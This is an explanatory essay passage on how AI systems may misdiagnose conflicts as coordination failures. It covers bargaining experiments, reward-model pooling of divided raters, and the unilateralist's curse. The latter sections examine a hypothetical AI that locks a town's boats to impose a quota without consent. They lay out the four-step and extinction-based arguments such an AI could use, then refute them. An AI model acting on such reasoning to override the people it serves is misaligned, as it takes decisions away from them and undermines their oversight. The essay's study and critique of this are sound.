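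The other two environments, a repeated version of the concert table and a new Coin Game with two kinds of coin, involved bargaining. In the Coin Game, both players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The players earn the most in total by always taking cooperation coins, but one of them benefits more from this. Letting the other player occasionally take a disagreement coin makes the outcome more equal.

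Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat. Each of these learned two ways of playing, one that served a chosen standard of fairness and one that punished the other player. It switched to punishment when it detected that the other player had departed from the first. The researchers trained the agents separately before pairing them, as two companies might.

In the ordinary dilemmas, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining environments, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same standard of fairness, and much worse if their standards differed. The next table gives the scores for the new Coin Game. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards. An agent labelled "Either" can switch between the two standards.

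| First player's standard | Second player: largest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two standards scored 0.12 with the agents in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped positions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the rules suggest a reason. When the agent that wants equality is in the less favourable position, it occasionally takes a disagreement coin. Its partner expects both agents always to take cooperation coins, so it treats this as cheating and punishes it. When the agent that wants equality is in the better position, it would tolerate a few disagreement coins, but its partner never takes any.

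Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served an impartial standard of fairness. The agents treated anyone who cooperated on terms other than their own as a defector, which is the same mistake a modeler makes by including only one option called "cooperate". The experiment therefore comes close to showing misframing, although the researchers had built the agents to recognise only one kind of cooperation.

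The paper calls agents that could switch standards *norm-adaptive*. These agents first checked whether the other player was following a different standard. If so, they picked a standard again at random instead of punishing. When both agents were norm-adaptive, they scored 0.91, and one norm-adaptive agent was enough to raise the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to at least 0.69.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Column accepts only Stravinsky and Row accepts either composer, they will choose Stravinsky, and Row will get 2 instead of 4. So each company would like the other's agent to be the flexible one. Lower had the same problem when it accepted any offer that beat the status quo.

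These were small learning systems with advantages that companies and governments lack. Each agent had exact information about the other's payoffs, so it could not mistake the other's interests. The researchers also supplied both standards of fairness, and discarded some training runs in which agents designed to maximise the total settled on the equal outcome instead.

Later work with language models suggests that the problem persists. The models did poorly in GT-HarmBench's battle of the sexes even though each was paired with a copy of itself. However, unlike real negotiators, they couldn't communicate. Other new tests still concentrate on dilemmas with one cooperative outcome. According to Cobben and colleagues, one of these, CoopEval, compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in four social dilemmas with abstract payoffs.

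### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers also set payoffs when they train language models on human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a *reward model*, which scores answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well, so the scores serve as its payoffs. Each answer has one score, however many people took part.

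Suppose an assistant can recommend either a quota for the lake or no rules. Of the hundred raters, the sixty who live in Upper prefer the quota and the forty who live in Lower prefer no rules. In the standard formula, an answer whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). The quota's score must therefore be about 0.4 higher to match its 60 percent win rate.

The score would be the same if a hundred raters all found the choice difficult and each picked the quota six times in ten. The reward model cannot distinguish this case, in which everybody is slightly in favour, from the one in which the towns disagree. With enough training towards the higher score, the assistant will recommend the quota every time in both cases.

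Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the data, such as the rater's town. They proved that standard methods combine the ratings according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others.

Adding a third answer, which recommends a fee per tonne of fish, shows the effect this can have. Upper has most of the boats and would pay most of the fee, so its raters rank the quota first, no rules second and the fee last. Lower dislikes limits more than fees, so its raters rank no rules first, the fee second and the quota last. Each pair of answers comes up equally often.

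| Answer | Wins against the quota | Wins against no rules | Wins against the fee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quota** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **No rules** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **Fee** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will now rank no rules first, the quota second and the fee last. The quota still beats no rules by 60 to 40 when people compare them directly, and has fallen to second place only because the developers included an answer about fees. An assistant that used these scores as the payoffs of "the lake's residents" would treat a divided population as one player, as in the climate example, and give that player a ranking that nobody in either town holds.

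The comparisons also don't record how much people care. The data would be the same if the quota helped each of the sixty only a little and ruined each of the forty. In one of the paper's examples, a company asks students to rate an assistant that advises on applying to college. Most of the students are well off and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly from this change, but it seriously harms those who needed the grant.

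Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The developers could take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the quota. The researchers found that the method could detect hidden context in real training data, where some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. But the developers couldn't tell from a wide range whether the raters have different values, live in different circumstances or just made mistakes. To find out, they would have to ask the raters, who, like the towns, may have reason to misreport what they want.

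Pooling ratings does little harm when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as correct arithmetic. Many of the ratings that developers collect are probably of this kind. But nothing in the method flags questions on which raters' interests may conflict, such as fishing rights.

### From these experiments to more powerful systems

None of the tests described here gives a model an account of a dispute without saying whether the parties share an interest, then checks whether the model invents a shared interest. Any claim that a much more capable AI would misframe disputes is therefore an inference. Such a system may not use payoff tables. Its *world model* (its internal picture of how the world works) could represent thousands of people separately, including Cora and the coal miners.

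A more capable system would probably avoid some of the mistakes described in earlier sections. If it can read every parish record, it is less likely to choose an overgrazed common as its baseline when the village regulated grazing. It would have more trouble finding out how Lower ranks two outcomes if Lower has never had to choose between them and has a reason to lie. Training could also make things worse if a system's developers rewarded it for finding agreements and nobody checked whether the parties wanted them.

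Researchers could test part of this fairly easily by giving a model three versions of the lake story with the same boats, catches and behaviour. In the first, Lower says privately that it would welcome a quota that bound both towns. In the second, it says privately that it would rather keep fishing heavily. The third leaves out Lower's preference. The model would recommend what to do next, but could ask the towns a question first. A good adviser would support the quota in the first version, suggest bargaining or leaving things alone in the second, and ask Lower what it wants in the third.

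A model could pass this test and still fail on real disputes, because real parties often conceal what is stated plainly in the first two stories. Historical cases would be more realistic, particularly those in which private records later revealed what a government had wanted. But historians' conclusions may be in a language model's training data, and historians still disagree about many disputes.

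## From a mistaken diagnosis to unilateral action by an AI

If an AI adviser mistakes deadlock for a prisoner's dilemma, the parties can ignore its advice, but the mistake matters much more if the AI can act on it. Suppose Upper and Lower have let an AI system run both their harbours, where it schedules repairs, sells fuel and can lock any boat's engine. It could impose a quota without asking anyone, by locking the engines of half the boats.

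### An argument for not asking

The AI could justify this in four steps:

1. The towns are stuck in a coordination failure. Both fish heavily and land 2 tonnes each, when they could land 3.
2. Both towns therefore prefer the outcome in which both fish lightly.
3. Because they prefer it, both would consent to being moved there.
4. Moving them there therefore respects their wishes.

The opening claim is false if Lower dislikes limits as much as it does in the second lake table, where the quota harms Lower. The AI could recheck its reasoning many times without finding the mistake, because the mistake is in the payoffs. It might not learn much from Lower's protests either, if it takes them for an attempt to get a side payment.

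Even if the payoffs are right and both towns want only fish, we can't infer their consent from their preferences. In the first cap table, Bill and Rose would both rather swap caps than keep their own. If a neighbour broke into their houses at night and swapped the caps, each would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2, but neither would have given the neighbour permission to come in.

A defender of the argument could reply that "swapped by a burglar" should have its own, lower payoff, just as Lower may resent fishing lightly under inspection but not when it chooses to. That is correct, and it will often show that the intervention was not a Pareto improvement. But even if the modeler includes everything and finds that Lower would still come out slightly ahead, Lower has not consented until it says yes, and it is free to refuse even for a bad reason.

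The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, he would have accepted $100 for a painting on Monday, before he knew its value, but that doesn't make it fair to force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday, after he has learned that it is valuable.

People also care about who carries out a change. The towns might accept a human inspector they can dismiss but refuse an AI that controls every engine. Once the AI has locked the boats because it thought this was best, the towns have to wonder what else it will lock. The AI would also have to choose the terms of the agreement. Lower prefers agreement A to no agreement, but it never agreed to let the AI choose between A and B.

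Besides, if the AI's diagnosis is right, asking should usually work, because both towns would vote for the quota. To justify skipping the vote, the AI needs to point to some further obstacle, such as a lack of time or a town that holds out for a larger share. Most people approve of surgeons operating on unconscious patients without asking, because the patient can't answer and waiting could be fatal. But surgeons may not do the same to a patient who is awake and refuses, and Upper and Lower, like that patient, can answer for themselves.

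### Why the mistake may favour whoever acts

A diagnosis of deadlock tells the AI to leave the towns alone, and a diagnosis of a dispute over shares tells it to mediate and wait. Only a coordination failure seems to let it act at once and claim that everyone will benefit. An AI with any reason to act therefore has a reason to find one. The reason might be innocent, for instance if its developers rewarded it for solving problems. It might also be that control of the harbours would help the AI with some other goal. (Holcombe suspected governments of favouring public goods theory because it served them.)

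People's judgements of fairness tend to shift towards their own interests. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an older study in which one person had supposedly worked for 7 hours and another for 10. The experimenters told subjects that the 7 hours had earned $25 and asked what the 10 hours should earn. Subjects who had supposedly worked 10 hours thought they deserved $35.24 on average, while those who had supposedly worked 7 thought $30.29 was fair.

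Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues studied how this bias affects bargaining. Their subjects played the two sides in a lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. Both sides read the same case file, guessed what a judge had awarded, said what settlement they considered fair, and then tried to settle. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) summarise the first version, published in 1993, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher than students playing the driver did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large relative to the actual award of $30,560. The roles were assigned at random, so they caused the differences.

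Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. Some other trait might have made people both optimistic and stubborn, so *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) varied when subjects learned their roles. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that some subjects knew their side before they read the file, while others read it and made their guesses first. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and colleagues concluded from this experiment that the bias causes negotiations to fail.

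In the 1997 version, 98 business students played for points towards their grades, and both sides lost money for every five minutes without a settlement. Half the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs that failed to settle** | 9 of 26 | 1 of 23 |
| **Average gap between the two sides' guesses** | $21,783 | $4,676 |
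| **Average legal costs** | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the group's earlier research, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune.

Later results are less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar case to 468 law students, who played the lawyers instead of the parties. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but the bias in their judgements of fairness persisted. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reads the research as showing that the bias generally remains despite experience and attempts to remove it.

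*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports a bias about fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked both sides which other school districts were comparable to their own. A negotiator who picks the comparison that suits them acts much like a modeler who picks a convenient baseline.

This evidence all comes from people, most of them students with something to gain. An AI that runs two harbours has no grades to improve and isn't a party to the dispute. But a randomly assigned role and a small reward were enough to bias these subjects, and developers can give an AI both. If they rewarded it for every dispute it resolved, it might learn to read evidence in whatever way made a dispute look resolvable. The experiments with people are a reason to check for this, but they don't show that it happens.

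Researchers could check by adapting the same design. They could give a model the file on the lake many times, telling it in half the trials that it would operate the engine locks and in the other half that it would only write a report. If it found a coordination failure more often when it expected to control the locks, it would have a bias towards acting. Developers could also require an AI to list the objections to its own diagnosis, or to commit to a diagnosis before it learns what powers it will have. They can enforce these routines more easily with an AI than with a lawyer.

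### How sure would the AI have to be?

Suppose imposing the quota gains 10 if the towns are in a coordination failure and loses 30 if they are not. The loss is larger because locking an unwilling town's boats also destroys trust that is hard to rebuild. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the diagnosis is right, the AI can expect 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) from acting. This is above 0 only if *p* is above 75 percent.

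But the AI could also ask. Suppose a vote takes a season to organise, so it gains only 8 if the diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis is wrong, Lower votes no and nothing changes. Asking is then worth 8*p*, and acting alone is better only if *p* is above about 94 percent. If no vote is possible in time, the threshold falls back to 75 percent. (Both calculations add the towns' gains and losses together, so even a favourable total could leave Lower worse off.)

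An AI can be very accurate overall and still miss these thresholds. Suppose it correctly classifies 90 percent of disputes of each kind, and only 10 of the 100 disputes it meets are coordination failures. It will recognise 9 of those 10, but it will also mistake 9 of the other 90 for coordination failures, so only half of its diagnoses of coordination failure will be correct. For 75 percent of them to be correct, at least a quarter of all the disputes it meets must be coordination failures.

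### The unilateralist's curse

The risk grows when several systems can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everybody.

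If each of *N* judges has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose any one of ten AI systems can lock the boats on its own, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the quota is good for both towns. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 65 percent.

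All the judges in this model want what is best for everyone, and they overestimate the value of an action as often as they underestimate it. The action still happens too often because the most optimistic judge decides for the rest.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One way is to hold a vote. If the ten systems locked the boats only when at least six of them agreed, they would make the mistake about once in 7,000 cases instead of two times in three. Systems that can't communicate could require a larger estimated benefit before they act. In one of the paper's examples, where the typical error is 1, a judge should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 when there are two judges and above 1 when there are four.

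The vote works this well only if the errors are independent. Ten copies of one AI model would probably make many of the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongly imposed quota would be 10 percent whether they voted or not. This is much lower than 65 percent, but agreement among the copies would be no more reliable than the judgement of one.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the action has one true value, its contribution to the common good, which every judge is trying to estimate. If Lower objects to limits on principle, more accurate estimates of the catch won't help the judges decide how to weigh that objection. It then matters who gets a vote, since ten AI systems on the lake could be unanimous without any resident having voted. Bostrom and colleagues give a case where two of the three parties able to act are in favour, while almost all of the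 millions who would be affected are opposed. They suggest that a vote of everyone affected might be morally better, but they don't settle the question.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten parties can veto a good project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65 percent chance that someone will block it. Anyone who defends Wicksell's unanimity rule as a protection against intervention has to accept this risk.

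Some people think unilateral action has done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites this concession against them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in a useful direction.

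Ellsberg also left the decision about the war to voters and Congress, who could use or ignore the information he gave them. An AI that locks the boats takes the decision about fishing away from the towns. The AI could act more like Ellsberg by publishing its figures on the fish stocks and letting both towns argue about them.

### Nobody wants extinction

The case for intervening is much stronger when the aim is to prevent the end of civilisation. Nearly everyone ranks this outcome last, so the AI seems unlikely to have the payoffs wrong. It would also be impossible to hold a vote after civilisation had ended.

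Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives reasons to worry that ordinary politics couldn't prevent such a disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in a population of billions would want to use one, and police would have to stop them before the explosion. Another of his scenarios resembles a prisoner's dilemma with a vast number of players, in which each person gains a little from a slightly harmful act and together they cause a catastrophe.

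Bostrom concludes that a civilisation that draws a black ball would probably need far stronger global governance and policing that is far better at stopping destructive acts before they happen. He considers a system in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly. He doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he acknowledges that the same powers could support a tyranny. He is writing about what governments might need to do, and he doesn't recommend that an AI do it for them.

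An AI could nevertheless use his reasoning. If acting gains 1,000 instead of 10 when the diagnosis is right, and still loses 30 when it is wrong, the AI needs only about 3 percent confidence in the diagnosis to act. This low threshold makes the argument strong but also dangerous, because a system that accepts it will act on very weak evidence. The loss is also unlikely to stay at 30, because an AI with enough power to impose a policy on the whole world could make a mistake that nobody can undo. If a wrong intervention loses 3,000, the threshold is 75 percent again.

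As with AI safety rules, people who all think extinction is the worst outcome can disagree about what to give up to avoid it. Suppose permanent surveillance of everyone would lower the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would make sense to accept the surveillance only if you thought it was less than a hundredth as bad as extinction, and people could disagree about that. A third person might agree about surveillance but think the risk is much smaller, and a fourth might prefer to ban the dangerous technology instead. A fifth might consider an AI that imposes its own policies on the world to be a black ball.

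Nobody wants extinction, which justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it but doesn't settle which policy to adopt or who should impose it. In a real emergency, an AI might have only minutes, but it could still refuse to take part in whatever was causing the danger, warn people who have authority to act, and choose steps they can reverse. If a warning would come too late and only an irreversible act could save everyone, refusing to act would be terrible, but an AI that is wrong about the emergency may find the same reasoning just as convincing.

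### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published rules that forbid most action of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, version dated 21 January) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid drastic or irreversible actions, and high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. If Claude disagrees with them, it may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for authorisation or decline to take part, but it should not deceive them or resist being shut down.

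The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These limit what Claude itself may do, but don't require it to stop everyone else by any available means. Claude therefore can't use one of them to justify imposing a policy on others, which blocks the argument from extinction. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is supposed to hold back even in cases where acting against its overseers would be right, and accepts this because people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust it with such exceptions.

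"Would prohibit if asked" is a hypothetical, like the consent in the AI's four-step argument, but Anthropic uses it to restrain Claude rather than to justify action. A guess that people would approve doesn't by itself authorise a drastic step.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under versions of the Spec from late 2025, a model must pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself. It must not act as an enforcer of law or morality, such as a vigilante. An AI that locked the boats because it had decided the towns would be better off would be acting much like a vigilante.

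Written rules don't guarantee that an AI will follow them, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. An AI could also break a rule without recognising that it applies, for instance if it regards locking the boats as routine harbour management.

Rules against acting alone also don't cover every way an AI could impose a mistaken diagnosis. Suppose Upper's mayor gains control of the harbour system and orders it to lock Lower's boats, believing that Lower will be grateful. The AI would be following instructions, but Lower would not have consented. Both companies also tell their models to consider harm to people outside the conversation, so the AI might refuse. But if it shares the mayor's belief that the quota helps both towns, it may see no harm in the order.
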